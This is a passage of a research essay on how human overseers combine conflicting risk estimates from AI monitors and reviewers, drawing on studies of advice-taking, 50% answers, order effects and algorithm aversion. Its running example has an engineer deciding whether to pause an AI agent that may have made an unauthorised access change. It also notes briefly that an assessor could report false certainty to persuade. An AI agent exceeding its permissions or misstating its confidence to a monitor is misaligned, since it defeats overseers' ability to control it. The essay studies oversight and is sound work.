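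The effect of separate evidence was also less consistent for forecasts below 50%, where most estimates of rare harms lie. In the tennis task, it was right to move away from 50% because a random team wins about half its matches. An overseer of rare events should instead move away from the base rate, and none of these studies shows that people do this.

### Choosing a winner

Other people pick one forecast and disregard the rest. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 500 participants who used charts to predict hypothetical future events. The charts showed two forecasts in the first experiment and four in the second. Some showed only the middle value of each forecast. Others showed a range around it, a curve of how likely each value was, or a series of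 possible outcomes.

Padilla and colleagues examined 18 strategies. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others took a winner-takes-all approach and treated a single forecast as the most likely outcome. Participants also relied on features of the drawing, such as the point where two curves cross or the cap at the end of an error bar. A crossing point only marks a value that both forecasts rate as equally likely, though it may look like the place where they agree. If the forecasts are far apart, both may rate that value as very unlikely.

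Choosing one estimate can be reasonable, since the other assessor may have opened the wrong log, but the overseer needs to be fairly sure which assessor is right. Suppose exactly one of the two probabilities is correct. The average misses it by half the gap between them, while a wrong choice misses it by the whole gap, so its squared error is four times as large. Measured by squared error, choosing therefore beats averaging on average only if the overseer is more than 75% sure of having picked the right assessor.

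The charts showed a spread of possible values, but a monitor usually reports a single figure, so the mistakes with crossing points and end caps may not occur with a simple dashboard. People would probably still be tempted to choose one estimate, because this also happened in Piccione and Rubinstein's survey, which used no charts. In that survey, 14–20% of students who thought the trait or outcome was rare gave the higher figure.

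### The overseer's own first estimate

An overseer who has already read the log has a third estimate, their own. When Yaniv's students had one adviser, they moved only 27% of the way towards the advice. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, tested whether having more advisers would change this. They asked 170 students for the dates of historical events, again with a small bonus for accuracy, and then showed them two, four or eight answers from other students.

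More advice did not make people more willing to change their minds. They kept their first estimate in 38% of cases with two opinions, 39% with four and 40% with eight, although fewer than 5% of first estimates were correct.

When students received four or eight opinions, their final answers best matched a rule of discarding the one or two opinions furthest from their own and averaging the rest. When they received only two, the best match was the median of those two opinions and their own estimate. This may partly reflect the same habit of discarding distant opinions, because if one adviser is above the student's estimate and the other below it, the median is the student's own estimate.

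When people discard the opinion furthest from their own, their first impression strongly affects the final estimate. Suppose the engineer reads the log, puts the risk at 20%, and then sees estimates of 5% and 60%. The 60% is further from 20%, so the engineer drops it and averages the other two, which gives 12.5%. An engineer who started at 40% would drop the 5% and end up at 50%. If both engineers had weighted all three figures equally, they would have reached about 28% and 35%.

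The advice still reduced the students' average error, by 27% with two opinions and by 33% with eight. But their final answers were only about as accurate as the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates, which was the least accurate rule that Yaniv and Milyavsky tested. With four or eight opinions, the students would have done better to discard the estimates furthest from the group's centre or take the median.

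In a second experiment, 75 participants received one opinion near their own and one further away, both generated by a computer. They gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.71 (0.83 among the more knowledgeable half and 0.60 among the less knowledgeable half), whereas equal weighting of the three estimates would have given it 0.33. The two advisers together got the remaining 0.29, hardly more than a single adviser got in Yaniv's earlier study. This comparison is rough because some of the computer's advice pointed away from the correct answer, but a second adviser seems to add little to the total influence of other people.

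All these experiments used dates, and the participants knew little about their advisers. A good track record might make advice harder to dismiss. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this with 89 people who watched a cloud of dots for half a second and judged which way it was moving. Participants gave a direction and their confidence in it, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They learned the correct answer after every trial.

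Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, completing 54 trials with each. The researchers set the advisers' characteristics relative to the participant's. One adviser was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant, and another 20 points less often. Others were more or less confident, or differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In the second experiment, the researchers also explicitly told participants about each adviser's record and their own.

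Participants adjusted to the advisers they had, which generally improved their accuracy, but they fell well short of a Bayesian model that had the same information. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence, and they did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual cases. Participants who had the full description still made both errors. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers.

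This suggests that it isn't enough to show an engineer how well calibrated a monitor is. The engineer may know that the monitor's high-confidence alerts are nearly always right and still give a particular alert too little weight. Zonca and colleagues' participants had immediate feedback on hundreds of trials, which an on-call engineer will rarely get.

### What to expect from an overseer

An engineer who sees risk estimates of 5% and 60% before forming a view will most likely compromise, and the best single guess for their answer is around 30%. A sizeable minority will adopt one of the two estimates. Few will go above 60%, even if the base rate and separate evidence justify 79%.

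Overseers are more likely to go beyond both estimates when the assessors closely agree on an extreme forecast, when the assessors state the risk in words rather than numbers, or when it is clear that the assessors examined different things. Even then, overseers will probably not go far enough. If both estimates are below 50%, they may go lower than both even when the base rate means they should go higher.

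If the engineer has already read the log, they will probably stay close to their first judgment and give less weight to whichever assessor's estimate is further from it. This pattern is probably the most likely to hold for people who oversee AI. It appears when people judge dates and moving dots and when they are paid for accuracy, and it is strongest among those who know more about the subject.

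It is harder to predict how experienced reviewers will treat the base rate. Piccione and Rubinstein's students had two minutes to think about an unfamiliar problem. A reviewer who has closed hundreds of alerts has seen how rarely they matter, and may allow for that without calculating anything. But that experience could also lead the reviewer to dismiss a report of 5%, even though it is above the base rate.

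## When does an answer of 50% mean "I don't know"?

Three engineers can enter the same 50% on the dashboard for different reasons. One receives estimates of 10% and 90% and averages them. Another can't make sense of the two estimates and enters 50% because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday way of saying "I have no idea." The third has looked into the case and concluded that the chance really is even. Survey researchers have studied this ambiguity since the 1990s, because more people answer 50% than the risks in question seem to justify.

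### Too many 50s

Several surveys asked people to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and got conspicuously many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to the form of the question. When people have to supply a number, some write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", without having 50% in mind. In two studies, the blip vanished when people chose from a scale with explicit response options.

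In 1998, 15% of the answers to probability questions in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, were exactly 50%, according to *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012). Only 5% of respondents refused to answer, so people who were unsure mostly gave a number anyway. In 2002, the survey asked respondents over 84 how likely they were to live to 100. Few people of that age do, but 16% of the answers were 50%.

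Another 52% of the 1998 answers were 0% or 100%, which Hudomiet and Willis also interpret as a sign of uncertainty. An answer of 0% is especially hard to pool, because it makes both the log-odds average and the Bayesian formula give 0%, however high the other estimates are.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman later tested the response scale on a nationally representative Dutch sample (*Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 2018). They asked about the chances of dying, catching flu and other health events, and randomly assigned people to type a number, click on a line from 0% to 100%, or use the same line with a magnifier that appeared after a click. Both versions of the line produced fewer 50s, 0s and 100s than typing did, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Where the formats differed in how well answers matched people's health and behaviour, the lines seemed slightly better.

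A company could easily try this remedy on its own reviewers. But 1% and 5% are close together on an ordinary line, and the difference between them matters a great deal when the base rate is 1%. The version with the magnifier, or a list of options with several values below 10%, would probably suit rare harms better.

Numbers also seem to help people interpret someone else's estimate. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 participants probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. With numbers, the fifty-fifty blip was smaller than with words alone, and participants were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

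### Who answers 50%, and about what

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, studied what makes 50% answers more common in a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills were more likely to say 50%, as were people asked about events they felt they had little control over.

People also used 50 less often when the question asked for a percentage of a population rather than the risk to one individual. For the engineer, this would mean asking "Out of 100 access changes like this one, how many would turn out to be unauthorised?" instead of "What is the chance that this change was unauthorised?" The first question also directs attention to the base rate.

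In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. Respondents were more likely to say they did not know after answering 50% than after giving other figures. Not knowing the chances also accounted for the link between answering 50% and having low education or numeracy.

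The answers that people explained as "don't know" were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists. These answers therefore carried less information about the person's actual risk, but may still have carried some.

Overseers of AI systems are probably more educated and more numerate than the average survey respondent, so they may give fewer 50s that mean "I don't know". Low perceived control could lead them to give more, for instance when an engineer is watching an agent whose next step is hard to predict. Experts may also give such answers. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later developed a way to correct for surplus 50s and applied it to the judgments of specialists in groundwater pollution.

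### How many 50s are empty?

Discarding every answer of 50% would be wrong. Recent rounds of the Health and Retirement Study asked respondents who gave 50% as their chance of living to 75 whether they thought the two outcomes were about equally likely or were "just unsure about the chances". Hudomiet and Willis report that about two-thirds were just unsure, so the other third apparently did think the outcomes were about equally likely.

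In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) reached a similar figure without asking people what they meant by 50%. The data came from a 1999–2001 survey about a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values the investment might have after a year, and then the chance that it would exceed each of four amounts. If someone gave $600 as the lowest value, for example, their estimate of the chance of exceeding $500 should be close to 100%. An answer of 50% would contradict that minimum, so it probably carries no information.

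By this test, at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But the questions were unusual in that 50% was rarely a sensible answer, because for 70% of respondents the first amount was no higher than the lowest value they had just given. The share of uninformative 50s could be quite different where an even chance is plausible.

Gouret also found that answers of 50% made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers. Most of the others were round figures such as 20% or 85%. A company that questioned only its reviewers' answers of 50% could therefore miss at least 30% of the uninformative ones.

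Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, raise a stronger doubt about singling out 50%. They asked older Americans for their chance of developing dementia, and then whether the number was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could replace it with an exact figure or a range. Nearly half of respondents had only an imprecise probability in mind, and the median range was 20 percentage points wide. But people who had first answered 50% were no more imprecise than the rest.

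This result does not fit well with the idea that 50% is a special sign of ignorance. This may be partly because few people know much about their own risk of dementia, so those who said 20% or 30% were guessing too. More educated respondents were also more likely to give a range, although the earlier studies had found that they were less likely to answer 50%. Educated reviewers may therefore be just as unsure as other people but less likely to express it by answering 50%.

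Both results suggest that a company should ask how precise every estimate is. Asking can also change the estimate. In Giustinelli and colleagues' survey, a sizeable share of the people who gave a range chose one that excluded their first answer. People with a precise probability in mind tended to overstate very small risks at first and to give a lower figure when asked again. A reviewer might revise 15% to 5%, which would change the decision of an engineer who acts on risks of 10% or more.

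### When the estimates conflict

Hudomiet and Willis assume that a person with a vague belief considers a range of possible probabilities and reports the most plausible one, or 50% if no single value stands out. This model reproduced the clusters of answers at 0%, 50% and 100% quite well, unlike a model in which people report the average of their range. The first model's estimates for very likely and very unlikely outcomes were also closer to actual death rates.

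If overseers behave the same way, disagreement between estimates could lead them to answer 50%. Suppose the engineer thinks either the monitor's 5% or the reviewer's 60% is right, but has no idea which. The two values then stand out equally, so the model would predict an answer of 50%, although their average is 32.5%.

This is an inference, because the survey respondents relied on their own knowledge and nobody showed them two conflicting estimates. Budescu and Yu found that people are less confident when their advisers disagree, which gives the inference some support, since people who are unsure answer 50 more often. But an engineer who sees two figures can also compromise between them, which survey respondents could not do. Extra 50s are probably most common when the two estimates are about equally far above and below 50%, because 50 is then both the compromise and the number that expresses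 "fifty-fifty".

### Telling three 50s apart

Suppose the monitor reports a 10% chance that an access change was unauthorised, the reviewer reports 90%, and three engineers each enter 50%. Asha averaged the two reports. Ben could not make sense of the log and gave up. Carla found that the agent had permission for only one of two folders with nearly identical names, and the log does not show which one it changed, so she thinks the chance is even.

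The follow-up question from the Health and Retirement Study would identify Ben, who is unsure about the chances, and Carla, who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Asha could honestly choose either answer. The question therefore needs another option:

> What does your 50% mean?
> - I took the middle of the two reports.
> - I can't estimate the chance.
> - I think about half of the cases with this evidence would be unauthorised.

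The overseer can use Carla's 50% as it stands. Ben's 50% should not count as an estimate, so the overseer is left with the two original reports. Asha's 50% also adds no new information. If the two reports rest on separate evidence and the base rate is 1%, they combine to 99%, so her answer is far too low.

People do not always know how they arrived at a number, and some may be reluctant to admit that they gave up. The overseer can check by asking what the engineer would have entered if the reviewer had reported 60% instead of 90%. Asha's answer should drop to 35%, while Ben's and Carla's should stay at 50%.

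It would be better still if Ben did not have to enter 50% at all. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes an option for experts who advise the European Food Safety Authority and find it hard to state a probability. They can choose one or more of nine ranges from a table. Choosing all nine gives a range of 0–100%, which means complete uncertainty. A company that copies this has to store the full range, because software that converts 0–100% to its midpoint would record Ben's answer as 50% again.

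### What a misread 50% costs

If only 1% of access changes are unauthorised, an estimate of 50% is a strong warning, because it implies that the reviewer has found evidence 99 times as common among unauthorised changes as among authorised ones. A reviewer who answers 50% to mean "I have no idea" has found no such evidence.

Suppose the engineer has only the reviewer's estimate of 50% and takes it literally. The estimate is far above the 10% threshold, so the engineer pauses the agent, which costs $500. If the reviewer knew nothing about the case, the risk was still 1%, and letting the agent run would have cost $50 on average.

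Combining a 50% that means "I don't know" with other estimates can make the error worse. If the monitor reports 5% and the reviewer gives such a 50%, the plain average is 27.5%. The Bayesian formula gives 84% because it treats the reviewer's answer as strong separate evidence. Without that answer, the estimate would be 5%, and the agent would keep running. An engineer who uses the Bayesian formula therefore has more reason to check what each 50% means than one who takes the average.

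Ignoring all 50s would create the opposite danger, because it would discard Carla's warning along with Ben's non-answer. An "I don't know" can also be a good reason to investigate further, particularly if the reviewer can usually explain access changes but can't explain this one.

Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" also distort a reviewer's track record. Suppose a reviewer has answered 50% for 30 past changes. For 20 of them, the reviewer had no idea, and the risk that the change was unauthorised was the base rate of 1%. For the other ten, the risk really was 50%. About five of the 30 changes, or 17%, will then have been unauthorised. If an engineer uses this record to correct the reviewer's next 50% to 17%, the new estimate will be too high if the reviewer has no idea and too low if the risk really is 50%.

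*What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) describes two procedures that can be used on records a company has already collected. Both infer how many 50s people would have given on an explicit numerical scale, then redistribute the excess among other values. The researchers tested the procedures on some of their own earlier data before turning to the groundwater specialists.

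As a simplified example, suppose a company has 200 old estimates, of which 40 are 50%, 120 are below 10% and 40 are other values. If a numerical scale would have produced only eight 50s, 32 are surplus. Spreading these in proportion to the non-50 answers moves 24 of them below 10% and eight to the other values. This assumes that the cases in which reviewers gave up were otherwise like the rest, which may be false if they gave up on the hardest ones. The correction can give the company a better picture of how its reviewers rate risks overall, but it cannot identify which eight of the 40 original 50s to believe.

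## Do people lean towards the highest or the lowest estimate?

An engineer who compromises between risk estimates of 5% and 60% may still favour one of them. In experiments with conflicting risk figures, people's own estimates are slightly above the middle on average, but the order in which they see the figures affects their estimates more than which figure is higher. Less evidence points to a lean towards the lowest figure, although an overseer's working conditions could well produce one.

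### Two studies of the same danger

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) surveyed 646 adults at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Participants imagined having to move to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease linked to pollution. For Area A, they saw two scientific studies that disagreed, for example one reporting 110 cases of nerve disease per million people and the other 240. Area B had a single, known risk, which a computer raised or lowered until the participant found the two areas equally bad. In this example, someone who gave both studies equal weight would find the areas equally bad when Area B's risk was 175 cases per million.

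When the two studies reported 150 and 200, which also average 175, the mean answer was about 178 in either order. Answers to the wider pair depended much more on which study came second. Some participants also learned that the second study was more recent.

| Order of the studies | Told that the second was newer? | Participants | Mean answer | Answered 240 | Answered 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
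| 110, then 240 | no | 58 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | no | 29 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
| 110, then 240 | yes | 94 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | yes | 74 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

The median answer was between 175 and 185 in all four groups, so the typical participant stayed close to the average. But 59 of the 255 participants gave one of the two studies' figures as their answer, and 58 of those 59 chose the figure from the second study, even when it was the lower one.

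The mean answers can also be used to measure the lean towards the worse figure. An answer of 191 is 62% of the way from 110 to 240, so it gives the higher study a weight of 0.62. With the order reversed, the higher study's weight is only 0.46. The average of the two is 0.54, and the same calculation gives 0.53 for participants who knew which study was newer. Weighting the studies equally would give 0.50, so most of the apparent lean towards the higher figure in the first row of the table comes from the order of the studies.

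Participants gave more weight to the second study. Those who knew it was newer gave it an average weight of about 0.65. Viscusi and Magat (1991), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication*, a draft report to the US Environmental Protection Agency on the same survey, describe this as roughly twice the weight of the first study. They consider some extra weight reasonable because a newer study can build on the older one and use better methods. But the order also made a difference when participants weren't told which study was newer, and that justification doesn't apply there.

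If the engineer behaved like the participants who did not know the dates, the engineer would answer about 39% after seeing the monitor's 5% first and the reviewer's 60% second, and about 30% after seeing them in the opposite order. With an action threshold of 35%, the order alone would determine whether the agent keeps running. The monitor will usually report first because it is faster, so the human estimate will tend to get extra weight from coming last. Some of that extra weight may be justified if the reviewer looked at more evidence.

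These numbers are only a rough guide for overseers. Participants considered an imaginary move and risks of a few hundred in a million. The higher study's estimate was only about twice the lower one's, whereas 60% is twelve times 5%. The researchers also told participants that both areas were safer than where they lived, to avoid alarmed reactions to an increase in risk. Overseers usually learn from an alert that a risk has increased, so they may react more strongly than the participants did.

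### One bad outlier

Part of the survey tested whether people respond to the highest estimate or only to the spread. Participants read that several studies of a fatal lymph cancer averaged 130 cases per million. For some, the studies ranged from 125 to 155, and for others from 105 to 135. Both ranges are 30 wide, so if people dislike only the spread, both groups should react the same way.

The mean answer was 130.4 for the range that extended downwards and significantly higher for the one that extended upwards. A drift towards the middle of each range would have lowered the answers towards 120 for the first and raised them towards 140 for the second, but participants moved only upwards. Viscusi and colleagues conclude that fear of the worst case mattered more than the spread. The typical participant again stayed close to the stated average.

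Suppose an engineer sees the average of ten monitors' risk estimates, 5%, along with the highest and lowest estimates. On this evidence, an unusually high estimate would tend to raise the engineer's own, while an unusually low one would do little to reduce it. The average already includes the high estimate, so the engineer would be counting it twice. That would be a mistake unless the high-reporting monitor had detected something the others missed.

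A later survey found a stronger tendency of this kind. In *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999) report that people gave disproportionate weight to the higher of two environmental risk assessments, whichever source it came from, especially when experts disagreed. Smokers gave the high assessment less weight than non-smokers did and were more likely to average the two.

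It is unclear why smokers differed. People who worry less about risk may be more likely to smoke, or living with one known risk may make another less alarming. Either could apply to a reviewer who handles alerts every day. But smokers moved towards averaging the figures, not towards favouring the lower one. The same three researchers ran both surveys, so an independent replication would help, especially if it balanced the order in which the figures appear.

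### Retreating to one's own view

Conflicting figures can also make people rely less on either source. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, asked 608 college students to forecast the average annual temperature in their area for 2011–2020. The students saw local records, with a recent average of 63.5°F, and marked their best, high and low guesses on drawings of thermometers. They then saw two outside forecasts, one attributed to government scientists and the other to environmental groups, and marked new guesses. Cameron varied these forecasts across 16 versions of the students' booklet.

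Cameron checked whether the students were "alarmist learners", who move further than the new information justifies. If a student's first guess is 64°F and both outside forecasts are 66°F, an alarmist learner might move to 67°F. Cameron found no sign of this on average. The students' new best guesses were roughly weighted averages of their first guesses and the two outside forecasts.

This is compatible with the mall surveys, because Cameron estimated a weight for each source rather than for the higher and lower forecasts. A student could have favoured the warmer forecast every time without predicting a temperature above it.

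The students did give their own first guess more weight when the outside forecasts were further apart. In a simplified form of Cameron's model, the weight on a person's own guess is

$$\frac{1 + \kappa d}{1 + \kappa d + a + b}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the outside forecasts, $a$ and $b$ represent the person's trust in each source, and $\kappa$ is how strongly disagreement drives the person back to their own view. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, sources that agree leave one-third of the weight on the person's own guess. With a $\kappa$ of 0.25 and a gap of 4 degrees, that share rises to one-half.

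Cameron's estimate of $\kappa$ for the best guess was clearly above zero. In a more detailed version of the model, the effect was larger for women and smaller for students who considered themselves well informed about the environment. However, women seemed to rely less on their own low guess when the sources disagreed about the low end, so the effect was not universal.

An overseer of rare harms who falls back on their first view will often end up with a low estimate. Suppose the engineer expects an access change to have the base rate of 2% and then sees estimates of 5% and 60%. Weighting all three figures equally gives about 22%. If the disagreement leads the engineer to put 80% of the weight on the original 2% and split the rest equally, the result is about 8%, below the 10% threshold. The engineer would then let the agent run because the assessors disagreed, even though both rated the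 change as riskier than usual.

### Conflict and imprecision

If one expert says 10% and another says 30%, their estimates conflict. If both say "somewhere between 10% and 30%", they agree, but their estimates are imprecise. In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, Smithson (2015) distinguishes conflict from imprecision by the number of messages each requires. A single message can be imprecise, but conflict requires at least two.

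Conflict between experts and imprecision in their individual estimates can look identical after pooling. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, give the example of a company that wants to invest in a ski resort and asks two climate experts how often winters will be snowy. Both experts may say 1/2, one may say 1/4 and the other 3/4, or both may say "between 1/4 and 3/4". Averaging, with each range replaced by its midpoint, gives 1/2 in all three cases. Reporting the full range of estimates instead gives 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 to 3/4 in the other two, so it still doesn't distinguish conflict from imprecision.

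People do seem to distinguish conflict from vagueness. Gajdos and Vergnaud recount experiments in which Smithson's students found conflicting messages more disturbing than vague ones that agreed. Cabantous found the same preference among professional actuaries, who received numerical probabilities much like those in the ski example. Actuaries estimate risks for a living, so they are closer to overseers than most participants in this research.

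Gajdos and Vergnaud's model treats the two dislikes separately. When there are only two possible outcomes, a cautious person facing a harmful event acts as if its probability were

$$\text{conflict: } m + \alpha h \qquad\qquad \text{imprecision: } m + \theta h$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $h$ is half the distance between the two ends. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\theta$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the person dislikes conflict and imprecision. For 10% and 30%, $m$ is 20% and $h$ is 10 points. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4 and a $\theta$ of 0.2, the person acts on 24% when the experts conflict and on 22% when they are both vague. Conflict is the worse of the two whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta$.

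In this model, the weight of 0.54 from the mall survey corresponds to an $\alpha$ of only 0.08. With estimates of 5% and 60%, this raises the engineer's combined estimate from 32.5% to about 35%, which is still far too low if the two assessors used separate evidence.

Smithson also describes an online study with 395 usable responses that tested what people see as conflict. As expected, 84% thought that two different exact figures conflicted more than two identical ranges. But most participants also saw conflict when one range sat inside another with the same midpoint, such as 15–25% inside 10–30%. In fact, 61.5% thought such a pair conflicted more than two partly overlapping ranges of equal width, even though the endpoints differed by the same amounts in both pairs. One explanation is that people read a difference in vagueness as disagreement. A reviewer who honestly gives a wider range than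 the monitor might then appear to contradict it.

The preference for vague agreement may weaken when one source is certain. Suppose one expert says 0% and another says 20%. The first claims to know that nothing is wrong, perhaps because they have found the written approval. The overseer might sensibly give that claim extra weight and treat the risk as below 10%. If both experts instead said "0 to 20%", neither would be claiming to know that nothing is wrong, and the overseer might treat the risk as above 10%. Similarly, an expert who says 100% could lead the overseer to settle on a risk above the midpoint of the two estimates.

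This makes unjustified certainty dangerous. An assessor who has learned that confident reports are more persuasive has a reason to report 0% when they believe the risk is 5%. The overseer can ask what evidence ruled out the harm and check how often the assessor's earlier reports of 0% were wrong.

### Is leaning towards the worst figure irrational?

Viscusi and colleagues say that answers above 175 depart from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a one-off decision depends only on the average probability, not on how precise it is. They add that in repeated decisions people should prefer the uncertain option. A gambler with two slot machines should try the one with unknown odds, because they can stay if it pays well and switch if it doesn't. An overseer can similarly learn about an agent by letting it run, but only if someone will notice any harm and can undo it.

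However, the mall survey does not show that participants believed the higher figure, because their answers combined a belief about the risk with a dislike of uncertainty. Participants were asked which known risk would be as bad as the uncertain one. Someone might have thought 175 was the best estimate and still have accepted a known risk of 190 to avoid the uncertainty.

The right estimate may also not have been 175. Participants knew that their current area was riskier than either alternative, so someone who distrusted two studies that disagreed so widely could reasonably have moved towards that higher risk. But a statistician who thought the studies were wrong by some multiple, rather than by some number of cases, would take the square root of 110 × 240 and get 162, which would make even 175 too high.

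To distinguish belief from caution, researchers have to ask for a probability and a decision separately. They can also pay participants according to the Brier score, so that exaggerating the risk lowers their expected pay. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and reports 20% can expect a score of 0.16. Reporting 30% to be safe gives an expected score of 0.17, which is worse because lower scores are better.

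Some evidence suggests that people mostly choose the middle when they only have to state a belief. A survey asked lay people in 24 countries how they understood phrases such as "likely" in reports on climate change. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. Smithson reanalysed 8,665 usable responses and found that the best estimate was within five percentage points of the midpoint between the lowest and highest about 75% of the time. But participants were interpreting imprecise wording, and they may not do the same when two experts disagree.

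People will also act on a danger they are not convinced exists. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* reports a survey about three publicised hazards in drinking water: traces of prescription drugs, the chemical bisphenol-A from plastic bottles and the weedkiller atrazine. Even people who were unsure whether a hazard posed any risk to them were willing to pay substantial amounts to reduce it. Similarly, an engineer who faces $50,000 of damage should pause the agent on either estimate, so a colleague who sees only the pause cannot tell which estimate the engineer believed.

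People may also lean towards the higher figure because they distrust the lower one. If a company says its product is safe and a government scientist disagrees, it makes sense to doubt the company. If the company gives the higher figure instead, that figure is more credible because the company is admitting a risk against its own interest. A reasonable person could therefore favour the higher figure in both cases, so the 1999 finding that the lean did not depend on the source does not rule out suspicion as an explanation.

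A better test uses two sources with the same interests, or no named sources. The 1991 survey comes closer to this because it described its sources only as "two studies", and it found a small lean after balancing for order. Suspicion of the sources may explain part of the stronger lean in other settings. That suspicion could be justified when the team that built an agent supplies the low estimate of its risk.

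Organisations can build a preference for the higher estimate into their procedures. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser consider an agency whose two sets of assumptions imply cancer risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. They argue that most agencies would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be accurate. If the higher figure had a 20% chance of being right and the lower one an 80% chance, the average risk would be 2.8 in 100,000, less than a third of the figure the agency would use.

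An agency that wants to be cautious can act at a lower probability without changing the estimate. Otherwise it may apply the same caution several times. Suppose the real chance that an access change was unauthorised is 3%. The monitor's developers double it to be safe, and a team leader doubles it again. The engineer sees 12% and pauses the agent because the threshold is 10%, which already allows for the harm of a missed incident. An engineer who later learns that the estimate was inflated may start to discount every report, including the accurate ones.

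### Leaning towards the lowest figure

The clearest experimental evidence of people leaning towards the lowest estimate is the order effect. Of the 103 participants in the mall survey who saw 240 first and 110 second, 22 gave exactly 110. This suggests that about a fifth of people may replace an alarming first estimate with a reassuring second one, at least when the two are far apart. An overseer who asks for another estimate after every alarming report, but never after a reassuring one, will often hear the lower figure last.

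Workload and false alarms could have a similar effect, but neither the mall survey nor Cameron's study tested them. Participants considered a few figures at their own pace and had not just dismissed dozens of harmless alerts. In the earlier illustration using Anthropic's self-assessment, about 93% of flagged conversations were harmless, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would usually be right and might come to believe that the lower estimate is nearly always correct.

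Dismissing flags is good calibration up to a point. If the threshold for action is 10%, a flag that means a 7% risk does not justify action by itself. Dismissing it becomes a mistake when a second assessor has found separate evidence, or when the possible damage is so large that the threshold should be well below 7%. A tired reviewer and a well-calibrated one may make the same decisions on routine alerts and differ only on the few important ones.

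Motive could push in the same direction. If the engineer pauses the agent, colleagues lose work that night and know whom to blame, but letting it run will usually cause no incident, and an unauthorised change may go unnoticed. The engineer therefore has a reason to find the 5% estimate more convincing. The smokers offer only weak support for this idea, because they had no obvious stake in the environmental risks they judged and did not favour the lower figure.

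To test for fatigue, a company could give its reviewers the same pairs of estimates at the start and end of a shift, in random order, and ask for a probability before asking for a decision. If reviewers move towards the lower estimate as the shift goes on, fatigue is probably affecting their beliefs. If their probabilities stay the same but they order fewer pauses, they have become less willing to act. To test for motive, the company could tell a random half of the reviewers that nobody will blame them for the cost of a pause, and compare the two groups' probabilities.

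## Do people give an estimate less weight because an AI made it?

Sometimes they do, but the effect is usually small, and in some experiments people give the AI's estimate more weight. People favour their own judgment over anyone else's more consistently than they favour humans over machines. An engineer who has already read the log will therefore probably give too little weight to a 60% risk estimate, whether it comes from an AI monitor or a colleague.

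### The same number under two labels

Suppose the engineer would accept the human reviewer's estimate of a 60% chance that a change is unauthorised, but would treat the same estimate from the AI monitor as 40%. Whether this is a mistake depends on the monitor's track record. If 40% of the changes it rates at 60% turn out to be unauthorised, the engineer has only corrected its estimate. If 60% do, the engineer is source discounting, which means giving an estimate less weight than its accuracy warrants because of who or what produced it.

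Workplace records rarely show whether people discount an estimate because an AI made it or because of the estimate itself, since people and monitors give different figures on different cases. Researchers can separate the two by showing participants the same kind of advice and changing only the label. In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) did this with a judge-advisor experiment in which 275 people estimated how many objects were in a jar. Each participant could then revise their estimate after seeing one from an adviser who had looked at the same jar, often from a different angle. All the advice came from people in an earlier experiment, but the researchers told 75 participants that it came from an AI.

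Participants favoured their own estimates whether the adviser was labelled human or AI, but less so when they thought the adviser was an AI. Under either label, they also gave more weight to advisers who had a better view of the jar.

The preference for the AI label may have been rational. Participants had no record of their adviser's accuracy, and they may have assumed that software counts better than people do. If someone knows nothing else about a source, its label is evidence of its accuracy. An experiment therefore tests source discounting better if participants also know how accurate each source is.

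### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes two early papers with conflicting findings. An influential 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people forgave an AI's errors less readily than a human's, and introduced the term "algorithm aversion" to the field. A 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred advice from AI, and used the term "algorithm appreciation".

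Researchers have since tried to reconcile the two. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which explains people's choices by whether the AI seems more capable than a person and whether the task seems to call for personal treatment. People readily use AI to forecast stock prices, for example. On this account, people should show little resistance to a monitor that reads access logs, since they don't expect that task to need personal treatment.

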